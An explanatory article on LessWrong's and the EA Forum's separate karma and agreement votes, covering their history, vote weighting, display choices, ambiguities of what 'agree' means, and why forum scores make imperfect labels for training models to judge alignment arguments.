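# Separate karma and agreement votes on LessWrong as a way to tell quality from agreement

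## Why a single vote mixes quality with agreement

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making, and one of the places where researchers argue about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. From the site's opening in 2009, readers had one vote on each comment, up or down. After a trial in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), the site added a second vote to all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. Readers now use the karma vote to judge whether a comment is a good contribution that others should see, and the agreement vote to record whether they agree with what it says. This arrangement, called two-axis voting, lets a reader reward an argument without accepting its conclusion.

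LessWrong's interest in AI came from its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI safety. His essays drew in readers who cared about both rationality and AI. The team behind LessWrong also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a more technical site for AI safety researchers. The two sites share user accounts, and every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

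Karma is the forum's system of points. An upvote adds points to a post or comment, a downvote subtracts them, and the total is its karma score. A member's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written. Votes from members with more karma count for more, and members with enough karma can moderate the discussion under their own posts. The site also restricts how often heavily downvoted members can write. High-scoring posts stay on the front page longer and high-scoring comments rise to the top of a thread, so readers find them more easily.

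In its FAQ, first published in 2019, LessWrong asks members to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this" and a downvote to mean the opposite. Members can follow this rule and still vote by agreement, because they may want to see more comments that reach conclusions they think are right. Yet according to the same FAQ, the front page balances how recent a post is against its quality, using the karma score as the indicator of quality.

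Training a language model to judge arguments, or testing how well it judges them, requires arguments that already have labels. A label here is a score that the model learns to predict, or that a tester compares with the model's own verdict. Paying experts to grade thousands of arguments is expensive, while a forum has years of comments already scored by readers who know the subject. Whether those scores make good labels depends on what the voters were expressing. They may have been judging quality, meaning how good a contribution or argument is (people disagree on whether it has to be correct to be good). Or they may have been expressing endorsement, meaning acceptance of a conclusion whatever the merit of the argument for it.

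### One comment and the votes on it

Suppose a post warns that future AI systems will learn to hide their real goals during training, and most readers of the thread agree. A commenter replies that present training methods make this unlikely. She argues in three steps, links to two experiments, and names a result that would change her mind. One step is questionable because it assumes that what holds for small models also holds for large ones.

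A reader might upvote her comment because he

- disagrees with it, but finds it careful and wants more like it;
- has thought the same for years and barely read past the first line;
- came to the thread disagreeing and changed his mind;
- sees that it stands at −6 and thinks it deserves better than that.

Another might downvote it because she

- thinks the conclusion is false;
- accepts the conclusion, but thinks the step about small models sinks the argument;
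- finds the argument decent, but worries that newcomers will come away with a mistaken belief;
- thinks it belongs under a different post;
- likes it, though not as much as a score of +30 would suggest.

Members described voting to move a comment towards a target score in the site's first year. In the discussion around CannibalSmith's *Positivist's guide to voting*, one of them distinguished hard votes, which push a comment's score as far as possible in one direction, from soft votes, which only push it back towards neutral. Someone who gives a soft upvote to a comment at −6 is saying little more than "not that bad".

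Suppose twenty readers each cast a vote worth one point. Twelve upvote the comment because it is careful and eight downvote it because they reject its conclusion, so it ends at +4. A sloppy comment in favour of the popular view also ends at +4 if twelve readers upvote it because they agree and eight downvote it for the sloppiness. Anyone who sees only the scores would think the two comments were equally good.

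A simple model makes the difficulty plainer. Let *Q* be the readers' average opinion of the reasoning, *E* their average opinion of the conclusion, and *a* and *b* the weights they give to each when they vote. The score is then roughly

*S* = *aQ* + *bE*.

With both weights at 1, a comment with quality *Q* = 6 and endorsement *E* = −2 scores 4, and so does a comment with *Q* = −2 and *E* = 6. An observer who sees only the score cannot work out *Q* and *E* from it, and does not know the weights either. In statistical terms, endorsement confounds the score as a measure of quality, because it affects the score and varies with the conclusion a comment reaches.

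Publishing more detail about the same vote does not help much. In *Proposal* (2012), the user witzvo pointed out that a comment with six upvotes and three downvotes shows up as just 3, and asked the site to display both counts. That would reveal that readers were divided but not what divided them, and in the example above both comments would still show the same twelve and eight. Witzvo did briefly go further and raise the idea of scoring posts on several axes, including the soundness of the argument and whether readers share the values behind it.

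One reply to *Proposal* argued that people vote for many reasons, but that with enough voters the noise averages out and the score becomes a pretty good estimate of quality. This is true when the reasons vary randomly between readers, such as a bad mood or a dislike of long comments, but not when they come from beliefs that most readers share. If three quarters of a community reject a conclusion, voters will mark down an argument for it whether there are twenty of them or a thousand, and the larger sample only makes the biased score more precise.

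### The first requests for a second vote

Members saw the problem almost as soon as the site opened. In a 2009 thread for bug reports and feature requests, one user recommended two votes on every comment, one for quality and one for agreement. The user argued that good comments with unwelcome conclusions could then rise to the top while everyone could still express an opinion, and that voters would have to notice the difference between the two judgments. The user also thought it would be healthy for people in the majority to read a comment they agreed with and find that much of the community thought the argument was poor.

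The first person to reply rejected the premise. He said he rated a comment's idea and marked the comment down if the idea seemed silly to him, since it had added nothing to his understanding. Another member made a similar point. He would often finish reading a post with an objection in mind, then find that somebody had already raised it in the comments. He upvoted that comment because it was an important contribution, and he also agreed with it. These are fair descriptions of honest voting, and they explain why people will often agree with the comments they think are good. But the two judgments can differ, and a post from the same period gave two examples: a well-argued, on-topic defence of theism for a mostly atheist readership, and an off-topic remark that physicalism is true.

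Others hoped a single vote would be enough if people followed a norm for using it. The post with the theism example offered a checklist for upvotes (whether the comment adds information, links to sources, or might lead somewhere interesting) and warned that voting by agreement would turn the site into an echo chamber. CannibalSmith proposed a shorter rule, to upvote whatever you want to see at the top of the page. Someone reasoned that if everyone followed this rule literally, most comments would fall below −4, the score at which the site hid them, because fewer than half of readers want any given comment at the top.

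Nobody could enforce any such norm, because votes were anonymous. A member could downvote out of disagreement without being seen, and might not have noticed doing it. The member who wrote the checklist admitted that his own cursor drifted towards the downvote button as soon as he thought a comment was obviously wrong. Members also had no other good way to register simple disagreement, because a reply that says only "I disagree" clutters the thread. One member refused on principle to feel guilty about occasionally downvoting out of disagreement, and predicted that people would keep doing it while complaining when others did. Another agreed that a strong norm without enforcement would mostly cause needless distress, though he thought a weak one was worth keeping.

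Even readers who sincerely try to vote only on the reasoning can still be influenced by their beliefs. One commenter observed that well-informed people tend to find opinions they agree with better argued. A reader who believes in physicalism will have a stock objection ready against an argument that opposes it, and will mark the argument down for failing to answer that objection. The same reader may have no objection ready against an equally unsound argument for physicalism, and so miss its flaws.

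In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, however, Yudkowsky argued that online communities decay when their members are too scrupulous to act against bad contributions. He advised readers who hesitated to downvote, wondering whether they merely disliked the conclusion, to trust themselves. That advice is sensible if the main danger is too many poor comments, but less so if the danger is that a community can't hear its critics. Because one button was used to judge quality and to express agreement, a voter had to choose which danger to guard against.

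The idea of a second vote had support from early on. In the discussion around CannibalSmith's rule, a participant evidently close to the site's development called the idea a "brilliant suggestion" and leaned towards adopting it, but the site was short of programmers and had more urgent work.

### Habryka's argument

The idea came up again ten years later, in 2019, when Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong and could act on it, described a conflict he often felt as a voter. He would want to upvote a comment to encourage its author to write more like it, but also to downvote it because he thought the argument had an important flaw and did not want other readers to come away with a misunderstanding. With a single vote, he had to give up one of these aims.

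He worried more about which arguments the forum ended up with. He thought many people upvote only the comments they agree with and downvote the ones they disagree with, which gives a strong advantage to arguments for what readers already believe. But the most valuable comments are likely to be the ones that challenge existing beliefs and argue rigorously for an unpopular position, so the voting system discourages them.

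Under LessWrong's karma rules, a dissenting comment that loses points would also move down the thread, so fewer people would read it. Its author would lose karma and may decide that another careful objection is not worth the effort. Members with more karma also cast heavier votes, so giving karma for agreement would give more voting power to people who agree with the community.

Habryka reported an impression and gave no counts. A position can also be unpopular because the arguments for it are usually bad, in which case a working system would give them low scores. With one vote, nobody can tell from a low score whether voters disagreed with the position or thought the argument was bad.

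He preferred a system close to the one requested in 2009, with two votes visible on each comment and only the approval vote affecting karma and sorting. He expected to upvote more comments under such a system, since he could register his disagreement separately. He also considered short reactions with the reader's name attached, as on social media. He was not confident in any of these ideas, and guessed that the extra complexity would probably not be worth it, as with nine out of ten ideas for features. A colleague on the team argued more firmly that same year that appealing to better habits would not be enough, because people will cheer for their own side whatever the rules are. He thought a site should therefore give them an easy and satisfying button for cheering that has no effect on how comments rank.

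### Why alignment research feels this more than most fields

In some subjects, a biased vote does limited harm because people can check claims in other ways. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and the result of next year's election will show whether a forecast was right. The same is true in parts of alignment research. If someone reports that a training method reduces lying in a particular model, others can repeat the experiment.

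Many of the field's central claims have no such check. Nobody can yet test whether a system far more capable than its overseers would hide its aims from them, or whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on their successors. Researchers argue from analogies, partial experiments and theory, and informed people disagree widely. When an argument can't be checked against a known answer, the judgment of knowledgeable readers is one of the few signs of its quality, and on these two forums readers express that judgment mostly by voting.

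A model trained on single-vote scores would learn whatever best predicted them. A comment's conclusion is usually easier to detect than a hidden flaw in its reasoning, so the model might well learn that some conclusions lower a score and others raise it. If it were then used to review alignment proposals, it would mark down the careful dissenter from the example and approve the sloppy comment on the popular side. The second mistake may be more dangerous, because people seldom recheck an argument whose conclusion they already accept.

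When people who have studied a question for years favor one answer, their endorsement is some evidence for it. But a model that has learned their conclusions along with their standards cannot serve as an independent check on them. Where the community is wrong, the model will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and on questions without a test there may be no outside result to show the error.

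## How the two votes are cast, counted and shown

LessWrong's team first tried a second vote on the kind of thread where it thought a single vote tended to work badly. In late 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published "Occupational Infohazards", a post that discussed the psychosis and suicides of people she named. With her consent, the team gave readers an "overall" vote and an "agreement" vote on every comment on the post. Only the overall vote affected the order of comments and the commenter's karma.

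Some readers thought it was wrong to test software on such a painful subject. The team answered that it was experimenting precisely because threads like this one went wrong. Most of the other feedback was about how the votes worked. Duncan Sabien, a frequent writer on the site, had expected the agreement vote to be on the left, but another reader replied that people would then click it, mistaking it for the usual vote. Somebody was surprised that clicking "agree" once raised the score by two, because they had thought the number showed how many people had voted. Someone defended the weighting in reply, because it kept the two scores directly comparable.

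One participant posted "Yudkowsky is so awesome!!" to create an example of a comment that people would agree with but downvote, the combination that seemed least likely to occur naturally. Another pointed out that the comment deserved upvotes as a useful demonstration, but upvotes would stop it from being an example of that combination.

The next trial, in the *Open Thread* (2022) for January, kept the overall vote and added four axes: true or false, hits the mark or misses the point, clear or muddled, and seeks truth or seeks conflict. Readers could also add emoji for skepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. They could cast strong votes on each axis, with the same vote weights as the overall vote, but again only the overall vote changed the author's karma.

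jimrandomh (2022), the developer who posted *Open Thread*, hoped the ballot would shape the site's culture by showing anyone who opened it what the team thought made a comment good or bad, even if they rarely voted. The highest-scoring reply, at +47, came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who was "closest to 'hate it'". He wrote that voting and reading both took longer, and that he learned little from the extra scores that he hadn't learned from reading the comment. He also expected to waste effort ignoring the votes on his own comments. A second commenter thought the ballot would annoy regulars but help newcomers, who seldom get enough votes or replies to learn from, and suggested letting them opt in. That comment scored +20 overall but −6 for hitting the mark and −9 for seeking truth.

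The user MondSemmel found four axes plus emoji overwhelming and predicted that a final version would have two or three axes. MondSemmel also thought the overall vote, truth, clarity and truth-seeking were too closely correlated to be worth scoring separately. Another user, MikkW, replied that the axes could overlap as long as each gave readers information the others didn't. MikkW also complained that the score disappeared when a comment had equal numbers of "true" and "false" votes, which made a comment that had split its readers look like one nobody had voted on.

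The team kept one extra axis and labelled it agree/disagree instead of true/false. After using it on more than fifteen threads, the team enabled it for all new comment threads in June 2022.

Sabien would have preferred a single control shaped like a compass, with good and bad on the vertical axis and true and false on the horizontal, so that one click would record both judgments. He feared that people would use the first of two separate buttons and mostly ignore the second. Another reader calculated that separate controls allow 25 combinations, because each vote has five settings (strong up, up, none, down, strong down), while the compass allowed nine. Separate controls also let a reader cast only one vote, for example to thank an expert for explaining an unfamiliar subject without pretending to know whether the explanation is right.

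The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, adopted the two votes in September 2022. The two sites share software that the LessWrong team wrote in 2017, according to LessWrong's *Forum Magnum* documentation. The EA Forum's team had planned a longer test in which authors would opt in, but this went slowly, and the results on LessWrong convinced the team that it was wasting a good tool. The team turned on both votes for all new comment threads and planned to review the decision in October.

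One reader there objected that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something and still wanting more people to see it. Another told the author that they had upvoted this comment for making a sensible case in good faith, but disagreed with it.

### A comment's path through the system

When the commenter in the earlier example posts her argument that present training methods make hidden goals unlikely, the site automatically gives the comment a normal upvote from her. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) announced this default, under which a post starts with a strong upvote from its author. Her comment's karma score therefore starts at 1, or at 2 if she has at least 1,000 karma. The site casts no agreement vote for her, so that score starts empty. At the 2022 launch, she could cast an agreement vote on her own comment, which puzzled several readers, one of whom suggested that the software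 should forbid it.

Because the two scores start at different points, a single vote can make them diverge. If the first reader is a new member who only clicks "disagree", the comment will have +1 karma and −1 agreement. The scores then have opposite signs although no reader has judged the comment's quality. Anyone counting divergent comments should first remove the author's own vote.

Readers use the karma arrows on the left to vote for more or less of this kind of content, and the tick and cross on the right to show whether they agree. They soon disputed what "agree" should cover. A single click casts a normal vote. To cast a strong vote, readers hold the button down, or double-tap on a phone.

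How much his vote counts depends on his own karma. These are some of the steps in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024:

| Voter's karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same weights. Above 1,000 karma, a tenfold increase adds three or four points to a strong vote, so the scale is roughly logarithmic.

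Supporters of weighted votes say the weighting keeps the site stable when many outsiders arrive. One argued that the top posts in a specialist section of Reddit are often those that reached a general audience, and may have little to do with the section's subject. A critic replied that strong votes reward people for exaggerating, and that anyone who suspects others of exaggerating has a reason to do the same. But several members whose strong votes had come to be worth many points said they now used them more sparingly. Most comments score between 0 and 10, so a ten-point vote can outweigh everyone else's.

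Weighting votes is harder to defend for agreement than for karma. It is reasonable for a site to give trusted members more say over what it promotes, as heavier karma votes do, but an agreement score looks like a poll result. Soon after the launch, a reader found a comment with an agreement score of −10 from a single vote and wondered what that could mean. Someone who did not know about the weights might have thought ten people disagreed.

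The arithmetic itself is simple. Let *kᵢ* be the points that voter *i* adds to the karma score and *aᵢ* the points the same voter adds to the agreement score. Either can be negative, or zero if the person did not cast that vote. Then

*K* = Σ *kᵢ* and *A* = Σ *aᵢ*.

*K* is the comment's karma score and *A* its agreement score. The site adds them up separately and never combines them.

Only *K* affects the comment's ranking, the author's karma and how often she can post or comment. Under LessWrong's published rules as of January 2025, a member with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week, and a member with −1 karma or less could write one comment a day. Harsher limits depended on the karma of a member's last twenty posts and comments and on how many different people had downvoted them.

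Under the rule set at the June 2022 launch, agreement votes affect neither karma nor sorting. The EA Forum's user guide, which also covers later features, repeats this rule. The software did not always follow it at first. One reader who opened a thread through a direct link found a comment with 2 karma and 1 agreement above another with 8 karma and no agreement votes.

Some readers wanted agreement to count in the ranking. One said his old votes had roughly tracked how glad he was that someone wrote a comment, multiplied by how much he agreed with it. He thought this better reflected what he would recommend to others, since he would rather send people to comments that are right. A team member agreed for threads where someone asks a question and readers just want the answer, but in open-ended discussions he preferred to reward whatever was new or surprising. Another reader proposed a slider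 that would let a post's author set how much agreement votes add to commenters' karma.

Counting agreement votes in the ranking would give popular conclusions back some of the advantage they had under the single vote. They may keep that advantage even if agreement is left out, because readers who combined quality and agreement in their single vote can still do so with the karma arrows.

### What +8 and −9 can mean

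During the launch discussion, Sabien saw that one of his own comments had +8 karma and −9 agreement. He could not tell whether the same people found it good but wrong, or whether some had upvoted it while others had disagreed with it. He wanted to know at least how many people had voted on each side.

Both explanations fit the numbers. In the invented example below, Ana, Bo and Chloe each have at least 1,000 karma, so their normal votes are worth 2 points. Dev has 150 karma, so his normal vote is worth 1 point and his strong vote 3. Emil, Fay and Gus have the same vote weights as Ana, Bo and Chloe, and Hana has the same as Dev. The author is fairly new, and her default vote is worth 1 point.

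| Votes | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Karma: +1 by default | Author | Author |
| Karma: +2, +2, +2, +1 | Ana, Bo, Chloe, Dev | Ana, Bo, Chloe, Dev |
| Agreement: −2, −2, −2, −3 | Ana, Bo, Chloe, Dev | Emil, Fay, Gus, Hana |
| **Karma score** | **+8** | **+8** |
| **Agreement score** | **−9** | **−9** |

In the first case, four people thought the comment was worth reading but its conclusion was wrong, which is the judgment the second vote was meant to make possible. In the second case, perhaps nobody made that judgment. Ana's group may have upvoted the comment because they agreed with it, without also casting an agreement vote, and Emil's group may have voted to disagree without considering how well it was argued.

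The number of votes would not have settled Sabien's question, because both cases have five karma votes, including the author's, and four agreement votes. Telling them apart requires knowing which votes came from the same person. Voting on LessWrong is anonymous, so readers can't work this out from the scores on the page, though someone with access to the site's database could.

Vote counts do help readers tell whether a score reflects many people or a few. The same +8 and −9 could come from two readers. One, with 2,500 karma, casts a strong upvote worth 7, which is added to the author's own vote of 1. The other, with 10,000 karma, casts a strong disagreement vote worth 9. A reader who sees two karma votes and one agreement vote will take these scores less seriously than if forty people had voted.

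Readers can also use the number of votes to tell when voters were split. Every vote is worth at least one point, so if the score, ignoring its sign, is smaller than the number of votes, some people must have voted each way. An EA Forum user noticed this on a comment suggesting that Jeff Bezos's climate money might do more good in neglected areas. The comment had an agreement score of 2 from seven votes. Seven agree votes would have added up to at least 7, so some people had disagreed with what the user considered a truism in that community.

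LessWrong shows the number of votes when a reader hovers over a karma score. This count was unreliable at launch, so counts from the first weeks should be treated with caution. One user described a comment that had only the author's own karma vote and one agreement vote from somebody else, but the site reported two karma votes. Someone replied that this was a bug and needed fixing.

During the first trial, GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, showed only the overall score. It added agreement after the launch. By default it displays the ratio of people who agree to people who disagree, with the weighted total shown on hover. In one example the ratio was 10:1 and the total was 19. If each of the eleven votes had counted for one point, the total would have been 9, so the other ten points came from vote weight. For the comment at −9, the ratio would be 0:4 in both cases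 in the table. If six people had agreed and fifteen had disagreed, with one point each, the total would still be −9, but readers could see from the 6:15 ratio that the comment had some support.

One LessWrong reader argued that a ratio suits agreement better than a sum. He thought it matters little whether a comment has low karma because readers were divided or because they weren't interested. For agreement, he wanted to know what readers with an opinion thought, without those who had none pulling the score towards zero.

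In the discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01*, one of LessWrong's developers recalled briefly displaying the total for each type of vote. The site went back to showing the score and the number of votes because he felt bad whenever he saw downvotes on his own writing, even though he could work out roughly the same thing from those two numbers. Another member said he would much rather see his downvotes, because he sometimes set out to write something controversial.

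Showing both scores on the comment eases the conflict Habryka described in 2019 between encouraging an author and warning readers about a flaw. In either version of the example, readers who see only the +8 may assume that the community accepts the commenter's case about hidden goals. The −9 next to it gives them a reason to look for the objections.

### Where readers can cast an agreement vote

Both forums introduced the agreement vote for comments in threads that began after the feature launched on each site. Older threads could keep the voting system they started with. The scores from the January 2022 ballot were still visible in jimrandomh's thread years later.

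Quick takes, formerly called shortform, are short pieces that LessWrong's software treats as comments on a page belonging to the member who writes them, rather than as full posts. Soon after the launch, a reader noticed that quick takes pages from before June 2022 offered no agreement vote, even on new entries. People on the EA Forum had the same problem, and one of them later found that agreement votes had appeared on their page without explanation. LessWrong's FAQ mentions the vote only for comments on posts, in an entry from July 2022 that still calls it "a bit of an experiment", so it is a poor guide to quick takes in 2026.

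Neither forum gave whole posts an agreement vote at launch, though readers of both asked for one. On the EA Forum, one person pointed out that it would separate critical posts that the community appreciates and accepts from those it appreciates but rejects. The difficulty is that a post usually makes many claims. One suggestion was to let authors name a single claim for readers to vote on. Someone replied with the example of Yudkowsky's 2022 post about why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. If the named claim were "at least a 50% chance of extinction", many readers might agree with it, and at a glance they would seem to have endorsed the whole post, which argues for something much stronger and in far more detail. This person preferred letting authors list several claims, with separate votes on each and no total.

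The EA Forum has since added polls that authors can place inside a post. Readers drag their picture to a point on a line between "disagree" and "agree" and can leave a comment explaining why. This records agreement with one stated claim, but only if the author chose to add a poll.

The Alignment Forum has its own karma score, separate from LessWrong's. When a member with Alignment Forum voting rights votes on one of its posts or comments on LessWrong, the vote changes both scores. A comment under an Alignment Forum post can have two karma scores from overlapping groups of voters, so anyone collecting labels has to decide which group's judgment of quality to use. LessWrong's FAQ does not describe a separate agreement score for the Alignment Forum.

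The lack of an agreement vote on whole posts matters more for telling quality from agreement, because researchers on these forums usually publish their longest and most careful arguments as posts. Under the 2022 rules, a post has only a karma score, so readers who want to reward its reasoning but reject its conclusion have to say so in a comment.

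## What an agreement vote is a vote on

When the LessWrong team launched the agreement vote, it told readers to use the vote to show how much they agreed or disagreed with the content of a comment. A single comment can state a fact, draw an inference from it, propose a plan and take a position in a quarrel with another member. A reader may accept some of these and reject others, but can only mark the whole comment with a tick or a cross.

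Suppose the commenter who thinks present training methods make hidden goals unlikely returns to the thread after another member has called her naive. She writes:

> Two teams looked for hidden goals in small models and found none. Large models trained the same way probably have none either. I have stopped working on ways to detect hidden goals and moved on to other risks.

One reader knows both experiments and accepts her account of them. He also thinks she is right about large models, but because of theoretical work she doesn't mention. He thinks results from small models are weak evidence about large ones. He would keep working on detection, since a mistake could be very harmful, and he thinks the member who called her naive was unfair. How he votes depends on what he thinks each button is for.

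| Question he has in mind | His vote |
|---|---|
| Are the facts she reports true? | Agree |
| Is her conclusion about large models right? | Agree |
| Does the conclusion follow from her evidence? | Disagree |
| Would I do what she did? | Disagree |
| Am I on her side in this thread? | Agree |

Suppose ten readers share all these opinions, each vote counts for one point, and two readers vote on each question. The agreement score is then +2, from six votes to agree and four to disagree. An outsider who saw those votes would think the readers were divided, even though they all hold the same opinions.

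Voters ran into this problem in the first trial. One member announced that he would use the overall vote as usual and the agreement vote only where its meaning seemed clear. He then asked whether agreeing with that announcement would mean "I believe you will do this" or "I will do the same". Another member thought Sabien's suggestion to swap the positions of the two votes was useful feedback, so he upvoted it, but he voted to disagree because he didn't expect the swap to have the effect Sabien predicted.

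In the EA Forum discussion *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions*, one user argued that agreeing with a whole post means accepting both its arguments and its conclusion. The user admitted that the vote is more ambiguous for people who accept only one of the two, but pointed out that they don't have to vote. If they abstain, the score will leave out readers who have thought about the argument and the conclusion separately.

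### "Agree" and "true"

Sabien had wanted one vote on whether a comment was a good addition to the conversation and another on whether its claims were true. He thought "agree" was a poor substitute for "true". He expected people to click it to boost whatever they liked, so the buttons would not train them to notice the difference between believing a claim and wanting to promote it. He named a handful of members he would have trusted to use the agreement vote to judge whether claims were true, but he would not have trusted the typical user to do so.

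This puzzled several people, because to them agreeing with a claim means thinking it is true. Habryka said that almost everyone he had interviewed understood the buttons that way. He mildly preferred "agree" because, like "approve", it names something the voter does, while "true" describes a statement. But he was willing to put "true" and "false" in the buttons' hover text, and Sabien said that this would probably resolve his worry, depending on the wording.

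The two wordings do mean different things when people write about themselves. One member listed some invented comments, including "I strongly feel that penguins are the noblest of God's creatures." Someone who disagrees with this is presumably not accusing the writer of lying about their feelings. A real case arose when Sabien complained that he found the two scores confusing and painful to read. Another member explained that a reader might vote to disagree because they didn't feel the same way, without doubting that he did.

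This matters because LessWrong members often begin a claim with "I think". Sabien proposed that readers should generally not cast an agreement vote on a statement of the form "I believe X", and should leave a comment if they believe X too. Habryka answered that this would destroy about 80% of the button's value for him. He puts "I think" before almost every belief that isn't obviously correct, so under Sabien's rule hardly anyone could cast an agreement vote on his comments. Voting would also depend on the author's style, because some authors write "X" where others write "I think X" and mean the same thing.

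Another participant traced the difficulty to words like "I", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. If someone writes "I see a parrot", a reader who calls this false means that the writer doesn't see one, but a reader who disagrees might only mean that he doesn't see one himself. The participant suggested that "agree" should mean "I could also say this truthfully". Habryka liked the phrase and used it to draft a hover text.

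This wording works well for "I think large models probably have no hidden goals", because voters only have to ask whether they think so too. It works badly for the last sentence of the invented comment, where the commenter says she has stopped working on detecting hidden goals. Anyone who still works on that could not truthfully say the same and would have to disagree, even if they thought her choice was sensible. One reader doubted that any such wording would help, since enough people would vote on a first impression of the icons and a quick look at the label.

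In 2023, LessWrong began a trial of more specific labels called reacts, which readers attach to a comment under their own names. One was "I checked, it's false", meant for readers who had looked up sources or tested the claim. In a discussion of the trial, *In a world where we have reacts, do you prefer to keep agreement voting?* (2023), one user guessed that at least a third of the people using this react just meant "disagree". This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that renaming the agreement vote "true/false" would have helped less than Sabien hoped. However, his label would have required less of voters than "I checked" does, so they might have found it easier to use properly.

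The "Locally invalid" react, meant to mark a step that doesn't follow, whatever the reader thinks of the conclusion, had a similar problem. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito announced that he had removed it along with ten other reacts. He had no examples to hand, but he had the impression that people too often applied it to arguments they merely disagreed with. He also thought that most arguments on the site are probabilistic, so a critic usually means that the evidence is weak rather than that the logic fails. One member objected that a faulty step is different from a weak argument, and that the site had lost its only way to mark faulty steps.

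*LessWrong Reacts* lists "Agreed" and "Disagree" as well as "Strong Argument" and "Weak Argument". A reader can therefore mark an argument as weak and still agree with its conclusion, but these reactions show the reader's name and don't count toward the agreement score.

Sabien also objected to how the number feels to an author. If the vote is about truth, he wrote, he would be sad to see −17 on a comment in which he had said a lot of true things. If it only shows how much he resembles other members, every comment he writes will carry a permanent record of how unlike them he is. He allowed that the feature might be worthwhile despite its effect on him if it helped thousands of others. Another member said he would be happy with high karma and low agreement, because it would mean he was adding a perspective that people valued. That conclusion follows only if the people who disagreed were rejecting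 his claims rather than him.

### Comments that make several claims

Even if everyone took "agree" to mean "true", they would still have to decide how to vote on a comment that is only partly true. One member thought such comments were the main reason to have two votes. It makes sense to upvote a comment for its correct, relevant claims and vote "disagree" because of its false ones, but readers can't tell from the agreement score which claims the voters rejected. An agree vote with a downvote suits a remark that is true but trivial, off-topic or unkind.

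The size of the problem depends on how people vote on a mixture. Suppose a comment makes four claims, 80% of readers accept each one, and whether a reader accepts one claim has no bearing on whether they accept another. The share who accept all four is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If a hundred people cast one-point votes and choose "agree" only when they accept every claim, 41 will agree and 59 will disagree, for a score of −18. If they instead agree when they accept most of the claims, disagree when they reject most, and abstain when they accept exactly two, about 82 will agree and 3 will disagree, for a score of +79. The readers' beliefs are the same in both cases. In practice, people who accept one claim in an argument tend to accept the others, which would narrow the gap between the scores, but it could still be large for the long, careful comments that someone collecting good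 arguments would most want.

If an author names one claim for the vote, as david_reinstein suggested in *"Two-factor" voting* (2022), readers with very different views could cast the same vote. In the earlier example of Yudkowsky's post "AGI Ruin", the claim was "at least a 50% chance of extinction". A reader who puts the risk at 55% would agree with that, as would one who puts it at 99% and one who rejects most of the post's reasons but is worried about something else. All three votes would look like support for the whole post.

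Authors can avoid this by letting readers vote on several claims separately. *DIY debate week* (Tremlett and Howard, 2025), which introduced the EA Forum's polls, suggested making an argument and adding a separate poll for each proposition in it. This lets a reader accept the premises and reject the conclusion, or the reverse. But the author has to divide up the argument and may leave out the weakest step, and readers have to vote many times instead of once.

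The polls also show who voted for what. When one user suggested that confidential votes would be better for some questions, Howard replied that the first version had been anonymous, but the team made votes public because it thought people would take them more seriously. A researcher might well prefer not to vote at all on an unpopular position in AI safety.

One LessWrong member posted a comment, then added replies that each contained one claim from it, so that people could vote on the claims separately. Anyone can do this without new software, but it fills the thread with fragments that make little sense out of context, each with its own karma score and its author's automatic upvote. Marking the text directly is tidier. In *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts*, a user who couldn't find a react that fitted a bad argument hoped that reacts on individual lines would help, because a reader could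 then highlight the faulty premise. The author can see from a few highlights under readers' names which line those readers object to, but not how many other people would accept it.

Other proposals replaced "agree" and "disagree" with probabilities. One reader imagined highlighting a passage and recording how likely it was to be true, after which the software would colour it red, green or blue according to readers' answers. He then noticed that his own comment made several claims at once, and said this was a problem for the existing system too. With probabilities, voters can show whether they are nearly certain of a claim or only lean slightly towards it, but they take longer to vote, and the claim has to be precise enough to have a probability.

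Recent polls on alignment suggest that this last condition is hard to meet. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) polled EA Forum members on single claims, including that aligning AI to humans will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to animals. One respondent, who took alignment to mean serving the goals of users and developers, disagreed completely because people could still want factory farms. Another assumed that alignment requires a precise understanding of good and bad, which would make it clear how to treat animals. The two may have disagreed mainly about what "alignment" means.

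Respondents also used the scale in different ways. The organisers meant "100% agree" to stand for certainty. But one person, responding to the claim that a world with many competing powers would lose more than 90% of its value, wrote that even the strongest "agree" felt like an understatement, because such a world might produce suffering far worse than lost value. She also was not certain this would happen, so she was trying to express both how bad the outcome was and how likely it was with one mark.

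For the next round, CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* added footnotes to define the terms, but readers still disagreed about what the claims meant. One thought "animal suffering will not persist" required suffering to fall to zero, while the organisers meant a very large reduction. Another critic said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He wanted claims as exact as those on Metaculus, a forecasting site that requires clear rules for resolving each question, and accepted that fewer people would take part. These claims were single sentences written to be voted on, so an agreement score on an ordinary comment is probably much harder to interpret.

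### Why disagreement says less

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Neyman wrote that people in his field, himself included, hadn't thought enough about whether a world with aligned AI would be better by their own values than one with unaligned AI. He then listed questions, such as whether a world created by misaligned AI would have no value or still have a good deal. When the agreement score reached about −15, he asked what the votes meant. People might have been rejecting his first sentence, doubting that the questions were useful, or reacting to the general feel of what he'd written. He could not tell, although several people had written long and thoughtful answers.

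An agreement score of +15 would also have been ambiguous, but less so, because there are usually more ways to disagree with a statement than to agree with it. A LessWrong member illustrated this with the sentence "blue is the best color". Everyone who agrees thinks blue is best, but someone who disagrees may prefer red or green, or think that no color is best. Similarly, a voter who accepts the whole of a comment with four claims accepts all four, but a voter who rejects it may reject any one of them or any combination, which gives fifteen possibilities.

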